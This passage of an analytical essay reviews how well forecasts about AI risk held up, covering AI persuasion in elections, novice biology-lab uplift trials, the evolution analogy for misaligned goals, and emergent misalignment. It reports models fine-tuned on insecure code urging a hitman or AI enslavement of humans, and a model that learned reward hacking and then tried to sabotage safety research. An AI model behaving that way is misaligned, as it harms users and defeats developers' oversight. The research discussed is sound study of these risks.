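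A field experiment could measure this directly. A campaign could offer a random half of its contact list a conversation with a chatbot shortly before an election and survey both halves afterwards, as Kalla and Broockman did with canvassers. Without information about people's earlier preferences, the researchers would need about 39,000 voters in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change in the vote. They would need more if many people declined the conversation, and it would be useful to know how many did.

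### How each claim fared

The 2024 alarm about AI and elections combined three claims, which have held up to different degrees. One was that AI makes false content cheap to produce. This was correct, and a fake recording of Biden's voice cost only $1 to make. But it was a poor guide to harm, because any serious campaign had long been able to afford convincing fakes.

The claim that AI can persuade people was also correct, at least for conversations that people agree to have. Simon and colleagues missed this. They mentioned chatbots that befriend people and then feed them misinformation only in a footnote, where they set the idea aside as "entirely speculative". No experiment described here has tested such long relationships, but nine minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot was enough to change people's opinions. Those who raised the alarm were also wrong about the mechanism. They worried about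 deepfakes and personal targeting, but the technique that worked was presenting a long list of mostly accurate facts.

No one has shown that AI changed the result of an election. The two years covered by the World Economic Forum's warning ended in January 2026, so on present evidence the warning was a false alarm and the sceptics' forecast was a correct dismissal. Both judgements could be wrong, because a shift of half a percentage point could decide a close election without showing up in a list of deepfakes. The sceptics also assumed that political messages have to compete for voters' attention, so their forecast will become less reliable as more people choose to ask chatbots about politics.

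## The sociology of science and AI help for novices in biology

People who were alarmed about AI and elections assumed that easily produced content would influence voters. The fear that language models will help untrained people make biological weapons rests on a similar assumption, that someone with good instructions can carry them out. Sociologists of science had studied this assumption for decades before chatbots existed and mostly found it wrong.

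### Skill that instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that written instructions do not convey. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and one of his examples was riding a bicycle. How sharply a cyclist must turn to stay upright depends on the angle of lean and the speed. Cyclists follow this rule of physics without knowing it, and memorising it would not stop a beginner from falling off.

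In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. No laboratory succeeded from written sources alone. The scientists who succeeded had all been in contact with someone who had built a working laser, and advice from a go-between who had never built one did not help. Some of the knowledge passed between scientists unnoticed. Certain electrical leads had to be short, and people who copied the layout of a working laser kept them short before anyone realised that the length mattered.

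Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons. They interviewed American weapons designers, who said they relied on judgement that took years to learn from experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded in 1995 that if countries stopped designing these weapons, the ability to make them could partly disappear, even if the documents survived. An experiment in the 1960s complicates their conclusion. An American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. The physicists produced a credible design, but they never had to build it.

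Kathleen Vogel studied an experiment, published in 2002, in which scientists made a virus from its genetic sequence. She found that the work depended on skills the laboratory had developed over many years, although commentators had feared that anyone with the published method could repeat it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared past biological weapons programmes and argued that a lack of specialised knowledge was the greatest barrier, and that even heavy spending rarely achieved what the sponsors expected. The programmes also suffered from secrecy and bad management, so we cannot tell from their failures how much of the difficulty came from a lack of skill.

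### Two inferences about language models

Language models learn mostly from text, which lacks tacit knowledge. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological risk, concludes that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and cannot be gained by reading the whole internet. This is mechanism transfer, because a novice lacks the same skill whether a person or a model wrote the instructions. The transfer holds only if the novice gets nothing except text. Revill and Jefferson had already argued that communications technology had partly eroded the tacit-knowledge barrier. A chatbot may erode it further by examining a photograph of a failed experiment and suggesting what went wrong.

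Test scores suggested the opposite. The Virology Capabilities Test asks practical questions about experiments that have gone wrong, and OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists in their own specialities. If novices mainly lack advice, those with such a model should be able to do much of what an expert can.

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in July 2025, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched a team of top virologists on that test. Most of the experts expected a model to do so only after 2030, but o3 already had.

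### The Active Site trial

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

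The researchers randomly assigned 76 novices to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant. The researchers told participants what to achieve but left them to work out how. The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

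The main measure, registered in advance, was completion of three core tasks. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three. Active Site gives the success rates for the individual tasks in its own summary.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
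| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The test for the last row gave P = 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time. None of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant either, although the difference for growing cells came close (P = 0.059). People with AI succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

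There were more signs of help in the steps before completion. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher success rate than the control group on 21 of them. That count overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a small early lead is counted repeatedly. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people finished.

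Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model. This would probably not have surprised Collins, since a video can show how to move the hands. People with AI lost some confidence in it between weeks two and eight, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### What the forecasters expected

Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, the last month of the trial. The institute then asked 77 people to predict the outcome before anyone knew it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare these predictions with the result. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

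| Median forecast of success at all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Hong and colleagues had also been too optimistic about the novices, planning the trial around success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%.

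The result is much stronger evidence against the forecast that 27% of novices with AI would succeed than against the forecast that AI would roughly double the success rate. If the true success rate with AI were 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. The trial's range for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so a doubling is still possible.

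The virologists gave the least accurate forecasts of both success rates. Perhaps they underestimated how much of their own knowledge is tacit, as a sociologist would expect. But their medians imply that AI would multiply success by only about 1.3, close to the pooled model's later estimate for the core tasks, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a factor of 2. With so few virologists, the differences between groups could also be due to chance. Forecasters generally expected too large an effect, as DellaVigna and Vivalt also found across social science experiments.

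Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After the forecasters learned the trial's result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. When they were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. A single year's outcome could not refute any of these estimates, as with Fischhoff's example of nuclear war.

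### Whether missing hand skill was the obstacle

The prediction, based on the idea of tacit knowledge, that mid-2025 models would not turn novices into virologists was correct, but it is less clear that tacit knowledge was the reason.

More than half the novices without AI managed to grow cells. The researchers had expected this to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. AI also seemed to help most with this task. Both groups did badly at assembling DNA, and part of that task is done entirely on a computer, where a language model ought to be useful.

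In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the chat logs and laboratory notebooks. The first analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials for this task as having asked for the right ones. Many of them had also asked for several wrong ones, and then used those. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked when they made their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, compared with 20% of the 60. The models had often given wrong advice.

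The 41% probably overstates the novices' manual skill, since those who chose correctly may well have been more able. Rodriguez and colleagues concede that nobody can know how the others would have done with a correct plan. Still, if bad advice caused much of the failure, better models could prevent that part, whereas a lack of manual skill would remain. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

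Some of their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, object to the concept of tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in weeks but need years of experience to diagnose an undocumented failure. They believe misuse would require only the basic skills, so they think biosecurity specialists rely too much on inexperience as a safeguard.

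The trial gives them some support. Within eight weeks and without a teacher, most people learned the warm-up task and many learned to grow cells. But only 9 of 153 completed the core tasks, which shows how quickly the chance of success falls when a person has to overcome several moderate difficulties. Someone with an even chance at each of three independent tasks would complete all three one time in eight.

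### Tests on paper, and people with training

Novices gained far more from AI when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult questions and design problems, some of which took up to 13 hours, to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. With language models, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices using models beat the experts, who had worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

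Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models cannot explain the gap between their results. A better explanation is that the tasks differed, much as designing a bomb, which the young physicists did, differs from building one. The fourfold figure is not conclusive, however, because ten of the participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, and everyone knew which condition they were in.

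Developers have mostly relied on tests of this kind. According to Zhang and colleagues, a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon was one of the reasons Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published studies, puts the uplift in that trial at 2.53 times. Participants in the Active Site trial could use the same model without its filters, but this did not significantly improve their performance. The precaution was reasonable given the evidence Anthropic had, but how well people planned was a poor guide to what novices could do in a laboratory.

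The need for tacit knowledge is less reassuring when it comes to trained biologists, who already have the hand skills and may lack only a particular piece of advice. The evidence on them also comes from written plans. In early 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students. The biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. A trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts also found no significant uplift. By 2026, a trial for Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview had found a significant difference. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although the assessors did not consider any plan fully workable.

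The tests were not identical, so the change since 2024 may not be entirely due to better models. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that working researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists with dangerous laboratory work. This gap is serious because people with some training were behind several of the best-known biological attacks, and such people are likely to benefit from AI before novices do.

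### How far the result extends

Because so few people finished, the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is still good evidence against a very large effect.

The participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph is the obvious way to ask about something they couldn't describe. But people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed much. In an essay for METR, one of the trial's authors suggests that such trials could understate what a model makes possible, because it takes time for people to learn to use it and for developers to build tools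 around it.

Some of the trial's conditions made the task easier than a real attempt, and others made it harder. The novices had a working laboratory, did not have to obtain anything, and practised on a virus that is easier to make than a dangerous one. But the researchers blocked email and messaging and did not let anyone post questions in forums. Collins's laser builders succeeded by talking to somebody who had already built one, and the trial ruled out that kind of help. It tested whether a model could replace an experienced colleague, but did not test what a novice could do with both.

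Video and robots could help novices overcome a lack of tacit knowledge. Novices can already watch techniques on YouTube, and an assistant that watched them work could correct mistakes as they happened. Hong and colleagues mention augmented reality as one possibility. Automation would remove the need for manual skill, and Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* is about building blocks for autonomous laboratories. Somebody would still have to recognise failed experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of that ability using raw data from 100 routine tasks, because older tests used tidy images chosen for publication. GPT-6 Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but models still fall short.

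### The missing repeat

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. The other hands-on studies are very small. An Anthropic study of eight people found no evidence of uplift, and results from a ten-person pilot leaned towards AI but were inconclusive. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described hands-on trials as at an early stage. The company had only compared written plans by a few novices who used either its new model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. One participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's total score. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the comparison falls far short of supporting that, because it was so small and both groups had AI.

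Cost only partly explains the delay. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a good set of test questions. But it took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running.

Two predictions for a repeat already conflict. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that better models could produce greater uplift. The forecasters who had seen the 2025 result gave a median of 7% for novices with AI in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. A trial of the same size would be too small to distinguish 7% from 5.2%. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6%.

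## Evolution, psychology and what models learn from training

Some novices in the laboratory trial failed because the models gave them wrong advice by mistake. A model could also give bad advice because training has taught it the wrong goal. Developers choose the examples and rewards, but they have much less control over how a model generalises, meaning how it behaves in situations unlike those in training. Some researchers have tried to predict this behaviour by comparing training with evolution. Psychology also has theories about how different kinds of bad behaviour occur together, but people mostly applied them to AI after a surprising result.

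### Evolution as a training process

The standard version of the evolution analogy comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on some objective. Training is an optimiser, because it searches for settings of a neural network that earn a high score. The network it finds may be only a bundle of useful habits, or it may itself search for actions that serve an objective of its own. The argument has five steps:

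1. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes.
2. Most organisms, such as plants, follow built-in rules that worked for their ancestors, but humans also plan how to reach goals.
3. Those goals differ from evolution's. Hardly anyone cares how common their genes are in the population.
4. Among our ancestors, pursuing human goals usually led to children. People with contraception can pursue many of the same goals without having any.
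5. Training may likewise produce a network whose goal led to high scores in training but leads somewhere else in new conditions.

Hubinger and colleagues also give a non-biological example. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. The agent could learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it entered a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

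In a footnote, they call the analogy "evocative" and to some extent an existence proof, but say they do not expect it to withstand intense scrutiny. An existence proof of this kind shows that one optimiser can produce another with different goals, but not how likely AI training is to do so.

Nate Soares (2022) made a much stronger claim in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects AI systems at some point to start working very well far outside the conditions of their training, in ways that let them reshape the world as humans, unlike chimpanzees, have. He thinks their alignment, meaning their tendency to do what their developers intend, will predictably fail to carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He argues that good problem-solving spreads easily to new areas because it is useful almost everywhere, while nothing comparable pulls a system back towards the goals its developers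 wanted.

### Whether AI training resembles evolution

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that human abilities took off suddenly, but attributes this to culture, which let humans pass on learning that had previously been lost at death. Natural selection adjusts the genome slightly once per generation, whereas a brain that makes two small updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If culture kept even one part in 10,000 of that learning, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. AI developers spend most of their computing power on training one large network directly, so they do not lose learning on this scale and could not get a similar jump by starting to preserve it.

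Pope applies the same distinction to contraception. Genes build a brain's reward circuits, and each brain then learns its values from experience. Someone born today learns values in the modern world rather than carrying them over from the savannah. Ancient and modern people are therefore more like two networks trained in different environments than like one network that left its training environment. On this view, the analogy is only a surface one because AI development lacks the cause of the human outcome, and Pope concludes that forecasters should give it no weight.

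Pope's reply is stronger against the sudden jump than against mismatched goals. The red-door problem can arise whenever two goals earn the same score in training, even if genes and brains learn at the same speed. Pope also allows that AI progress could become very fast if AI systems do AI research or seek out their own training data. He still expects a less abrupt change than the human one, and thinks developers could test for problems along the way.

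Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the dispute, uses a revised evolution analogy to give reasons for both reassurance and concern. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic, and traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how much people will supervise them. These assumptions seem to be the main source of the disagreement. Pope pictures developers who choose the data and can correct the result. A system that kept learning for years without such correction would look more like human culture.

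Another objection is that evolution has hardly failed to make humans reproduce, since there are more than eight billion of us. That fairly describes the past, but we can't infer from it what people will do with better contraception and more choice.

Dan Hendrycks uses evolution differently, treating AI systems as the organisms. He argues that competition will favour selfish systems because they survive and get copied. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that animal breeders also select, often for docility. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

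### Which predictions can be scored

The more modest prediction has come true in small systems. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end, which is the same problem as in the red-door example. A habit of running to the right would produce this behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the agents had an inner objective and searched for ways to achieve it. The comparison with evolution also added little to the prediction, because anyone could have made it from the red-door example alone.

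Nobody can yet score Soares's prediction of a sharp left turn, because he gave no date, no level of ability at which it should happen and no measure of how far alignment would fail. A system that behaves well today doesn't count against the prediction, because he can say that the turn hasn't happened yet.

Pope's position is easier to test. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI capability, predicted that none of the advances would severely weaken any of the techniques, and invited researchers to check pairs at random. He also wrote that training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations, and that any given part of a model's training data was unlikely to ruin its alignment. Less than two years later, an experiment produced evidence against these last two claims.

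### A narrow lesson with broad effects

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training the finished model a little further. The training data was 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user complained about a husband, it suggested hiring a hitman, and when asked for its thoughts on AI, it said that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment and first reported it in February 2025.

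According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary that followed the first report, the team discovered emergent misalignment by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits. The model trained on insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned with human values, so the team checked whether the rating was accurate.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
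| GPT-4o | nothing further | 8 selected | 0% |
| GPT-4o | insecure code | 8 selected | 20% |
| GPT-4o | insecure code | 48 pre-registered | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | insecure code | 8 selected | about 50% |
| Open models | bad medical, financial or sports advice | 8 selected | up to 40% |

The 6% on the pre-registered questions is probably a better guide to how widely the behaviour spreads. A critic commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* points out that clean replications with Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, gave rates of only about 4% to 6% even on the selected questions. The later datasets of bad advice produce a much stronger effect.

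The comparisons are more informative than the rates. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause misalignment. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class on computer security, the misalignment mostly disappeared, even though the code was the same. This suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could make a model comply with harmful requests, but models trained on insecure code usually still refused them.

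The effect also appears in more realistic conditions. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, the study's supervisor describes work at Anthropic in which a model learned reward hacking in coding tasks and then tried to sabotage safety research. For internal tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic had also trained models to answer every request, and it found some unintended misalignment in them. These cases are closer to real harm than malicious answers to a quiz, though Anthropic did not release the internal test models to the public.

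Pope's expectations were more accurate for mixed data than for narrow data. OpenAI researchers found that at least 75% of the examples had to contain insecure code to cause emergent misalignment. A small share of bad examples among ordinary ones may therefore have little effect, as Pope expected, but training on a few thousand bad examples alone can cause emergent misalignment.

### What the experts expected

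Before announcing the result, Betley's team showed researchers a long list of possible experimental findings that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real ones highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict the result, while Evans calls it "a little survey". We can't tell how unlikely the experts thought the result was, because they rated surprise rather than giving probabilities.

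The survey was still valuable as a check on hindsight bias. Once the result was public, several people on Twitter said it was obvious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, admitted that he would not have predicted it. Colin Fraser, another commentator, had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disrupt others in unpredictable ways, but said he was surprised too. His forecast was correct, but it would have fitted almost any strange result.

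In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. The nearest earlier idea was probably the "Waluigi effect", discussed online since 2023, which held that training a model to play a good character makes the opposite character easier to bring out. It did not specify that training on a few thousand pieces of flawed code would cause this behaviour. The team also produced the misalignment in a model that had never been trained to be a well-behaved assistant, so an inverted good character can't be the whole explanation.

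Emergent misalignment was therefore a miss for AI researchers. It was not exactly a miss for psychologists, because nobody seems to have asked them.

### Why the broad lesson may be easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues showed that a model can learn to sabotage code while remaining pleasant about everything else. To make the model learn this narrow solution, they had to add a penalty based on KL divergence, the measure used in the reward-model experiments. The general solution, in which the model becomes misaligned across topics, fitted the training examples better and held up better when the model's internal settings were disturbed. It also had more influence on how the model handled the kind of text it had originally learned from. Training tends to find solutions that fit well and are stable, so without the penalty it produces general misalignment.

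Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training could make a narrow solution easier to reach. They hoped that a model trained on risky financial advice would learn it equally well while becoming less harmful in general. No schedule they tried achieved this to a meaningful degree, but they tested only one model and one dataset.

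Evans suggests a reason why the general solution might be easier. A chatbot plays a character, and its original training text contains many people who are malicious in general but hardly any who are kind and honest except when they write Python. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model initially gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a generally malicious character and 1 in 100,000 to one who only sabotages code. If both would write the insecure examples equally often, the examples cannot distinguish them, and

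$$\frac{P(\text{general}\mid\text{examples})}{P(\text{narrow}\mid\text{examples})}=\frac{P(\text{general})}{P(\text{narrow})}=100.$$

The general villain stays 100 times as likely as the narrow one, while the examples are strong evidence against the helpful assistant, who would almost never write them. If the user asked for insecure code, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the examples would not be evidence against that character. This is only a sketch of what happens in a neural network. GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers most of the time, so it did not switch characters completely.

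There is some direct evidence that a character, or persona, exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gave a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters identical answers twice, once with an introduction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity gave a set of patterns associated with recklessness. Blocking those patterns throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random patterns made no difference. Adding the recklessness patterns to a model without the fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

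This is better evidence than the answers sounding like a film villain's, but it comes from one model. Blocking the patterns also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so Nadaf did not separate the general lesson from the specific one. The model had already been trained as an assistant, so the experiment cannot show whether the persona came from the original text or from that later training.

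Other work suggests that the original training text matters. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models from scratch and asked them to choose between good and bad actions by an AI. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. This rose to 51% when about 1% of the training text was invented documents about badly behaved AI systems, and fell to 9% when the documents were about well-behaved ones. After training as assistants, however, the models that had read about bad AI behaved better than the ordinary ones. Models seem to pick up expectations about how an AI behaves, but later training can change their behaviour in ways we would not expect if they simply imitated what they had read.

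### A brittle and uneven effect

Several papers from 2026 dispute the idea that a model simply turns evil. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data drew more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation uses averages for groups of up to 20 prompts and the layer of each network that gave the best result, so predictions for single prompts would probably be less accurate. Still, a developer could calculate the distances before fine-tuning a model. The finding also partly restores support for Pope's idea that training mainly affects similar situations, provided that similarity is measured in the model's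 internal representation.

How misaligned a model becomes depends on the form of its training data as well as the content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the substance the same, the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also tested Soligo and colleagues' finding that different kinds of bad data push models in the same internal direction. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77 in one model, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

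Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona, partly because instructing a model to act evil does not produce the same pattern of distances. This is persuasive against the idea of a single switch, but less so against Nadaf's version, in which fine-tuning could strengthen a persona more for some prompts than for others. Neither result refutes the other, because Nadaf blocked internal patterns during fine-tuning, whereas Li and colleagues compared which prompts drew malicious answers.

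In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated good and bad financial advice in training. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model, which then stayed aligned when the bad advice returned. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the team matched their lengths, the model could become misaligned again. This undermines claims that misalignment is easy to cure more than the evidence that bad advice can cause it, since the team reproduced that effect.

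Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models that misbehaved at nearly the same rate on Betley's eight questions often had very different scores across the eight behaviours. Training on harmless answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, which makes it unlikely that the test questions alone caused the bad behaviour. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of the differences in scores may be due to chance.

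### Whether psychology could have predicted it

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that problem behaviours tend to occur together. Richard and Shirley Jessor found that teenagers who drank heavily were also more likely to use drugs and break the law, and linked this to a general unconventionality. A language model could plausibly absorb such patterns from text about people, so that training it on one bad behaviour makes others more likely. But a correlation between behaviours doesn't mean that teaching someone one of them causes the rest, and programmers whose employers demand sloppy code, for example, don't usually develop authoritarian views.

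Self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed at about the same time, fits the details better. Bem proposed that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an observer would, unless the circumstances explain it. This matches the finding that a model trained to write sabotaged code becomes malicious when no reason is given, but mostly does not when the code is for a class. The insecure-code model's low rating of itself also fits, as does inoculation prompting, in which permission to cheat during training seems to stop cheating from spreading into other misbehaviour.

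These explanations came after the fact. Neither Betley's team nor Evans knows of anyone who used a theory to predict the result beforehand, though as AI researchers they could have missed a psychologist who did. *On Emergent Misalignment* offers another human parallel, that people sometimes do wrong precisely because it is wrong, but its author says this would not have led him to predict the result.

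A psychologist asked in 2024 could also have defended the opposite forecast. Some experiments have found "moral cleansing", in which people who have behaved badly try to make up for it by behaving well. A developer could not have worked out from the theory whether a model would compensate or get worse. Clustering and self-perception also do not explain why rewriting the same advice as code would halve the effect. Zhang and colleagues found some misalignment even after training on the most upvoted answers from a chemistry forum, and giving such answers is hard to describe as a problem behaviour.

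Other researchers have caused emergent misalignment by training models to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The Jessors' concept of unconventionality could be broadened to explain this, but a theory that can be adjusted to fit every new result after it appears is little help in choosing what to test.

Psychologists could still make testable predictions. If self-perception is the right comparison, a weak excuse for the insecure code should limit the spread less than a convincing one. If clustering is the right comparison, the behaviours that most often go together in people should also increase together in models. Domingues and colleagues' separate scores could help to check this.

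## What separates the forecasts that held from those that failed

The seven cases are a poor sample, because people tend to write about a forecast once something has come of it. A fairer starting point is a list of risks that researchers drew up before anyone knew the outcomes.

### A risk list from 2021

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, mostly researchers at DeepMind, listed 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), which they finished more than a year before ChatGPT came out. They marked 11 risks "observed", because there was already good evidence of them, and 10 "anticipated", because their likelihood had not yet been established. The anticipated risks are forecasts, and many draw on research outside AI.

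In the table below, "occurred" means there are documented cases of the harm outside the laboratory. "Partly occurred" means there is evidence of the behaviour, or of one part of the risk, but not of the main harm. "Not measurable" means the harm would leave no record that anyone could count or trace to language models.

| Anticipated risk | Literature behind it | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring private traits from a person's writing | Studies predicting traits from social media posts | Not measurable |
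| Revealing sensitive information, such as security flaws | Philosophy of information hazards, computer security | Partly occurred |
| Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Studies of propaganda, bots and polarisation | Partly occurred |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Studies of negotiating chatbots and machine-written fake papers | Occurred |
| Code for cyberattacks or weapons | Computer security, a developer's tests of its coding tool | Occurred |
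| Surveillance and censorship | Studies of surveillance and self-censorship | Partly occurred |
| Over-reliance on human-like chatbots | Psychology of human-computer interaction | Occurred |
| Exploiting users' trust | Behavioural economics, studies of recommender systems | Partly occurred |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | Labour economics | Not measurable |
| Undermining creative work | Intellectual property law | Not measurable |

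Three of the ten occurred, four partly occurred and three are not measurable. A fourth possible verdict, "not seen", applies to none of them.

The evidence is clearest for crime. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI in scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, although there is little systematic data on how common it is. It also cites AI companies' findings that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) adds that criminals have used ChatGPT to write malicious software. In a case of over-reliance, a New York judge in 2023 fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

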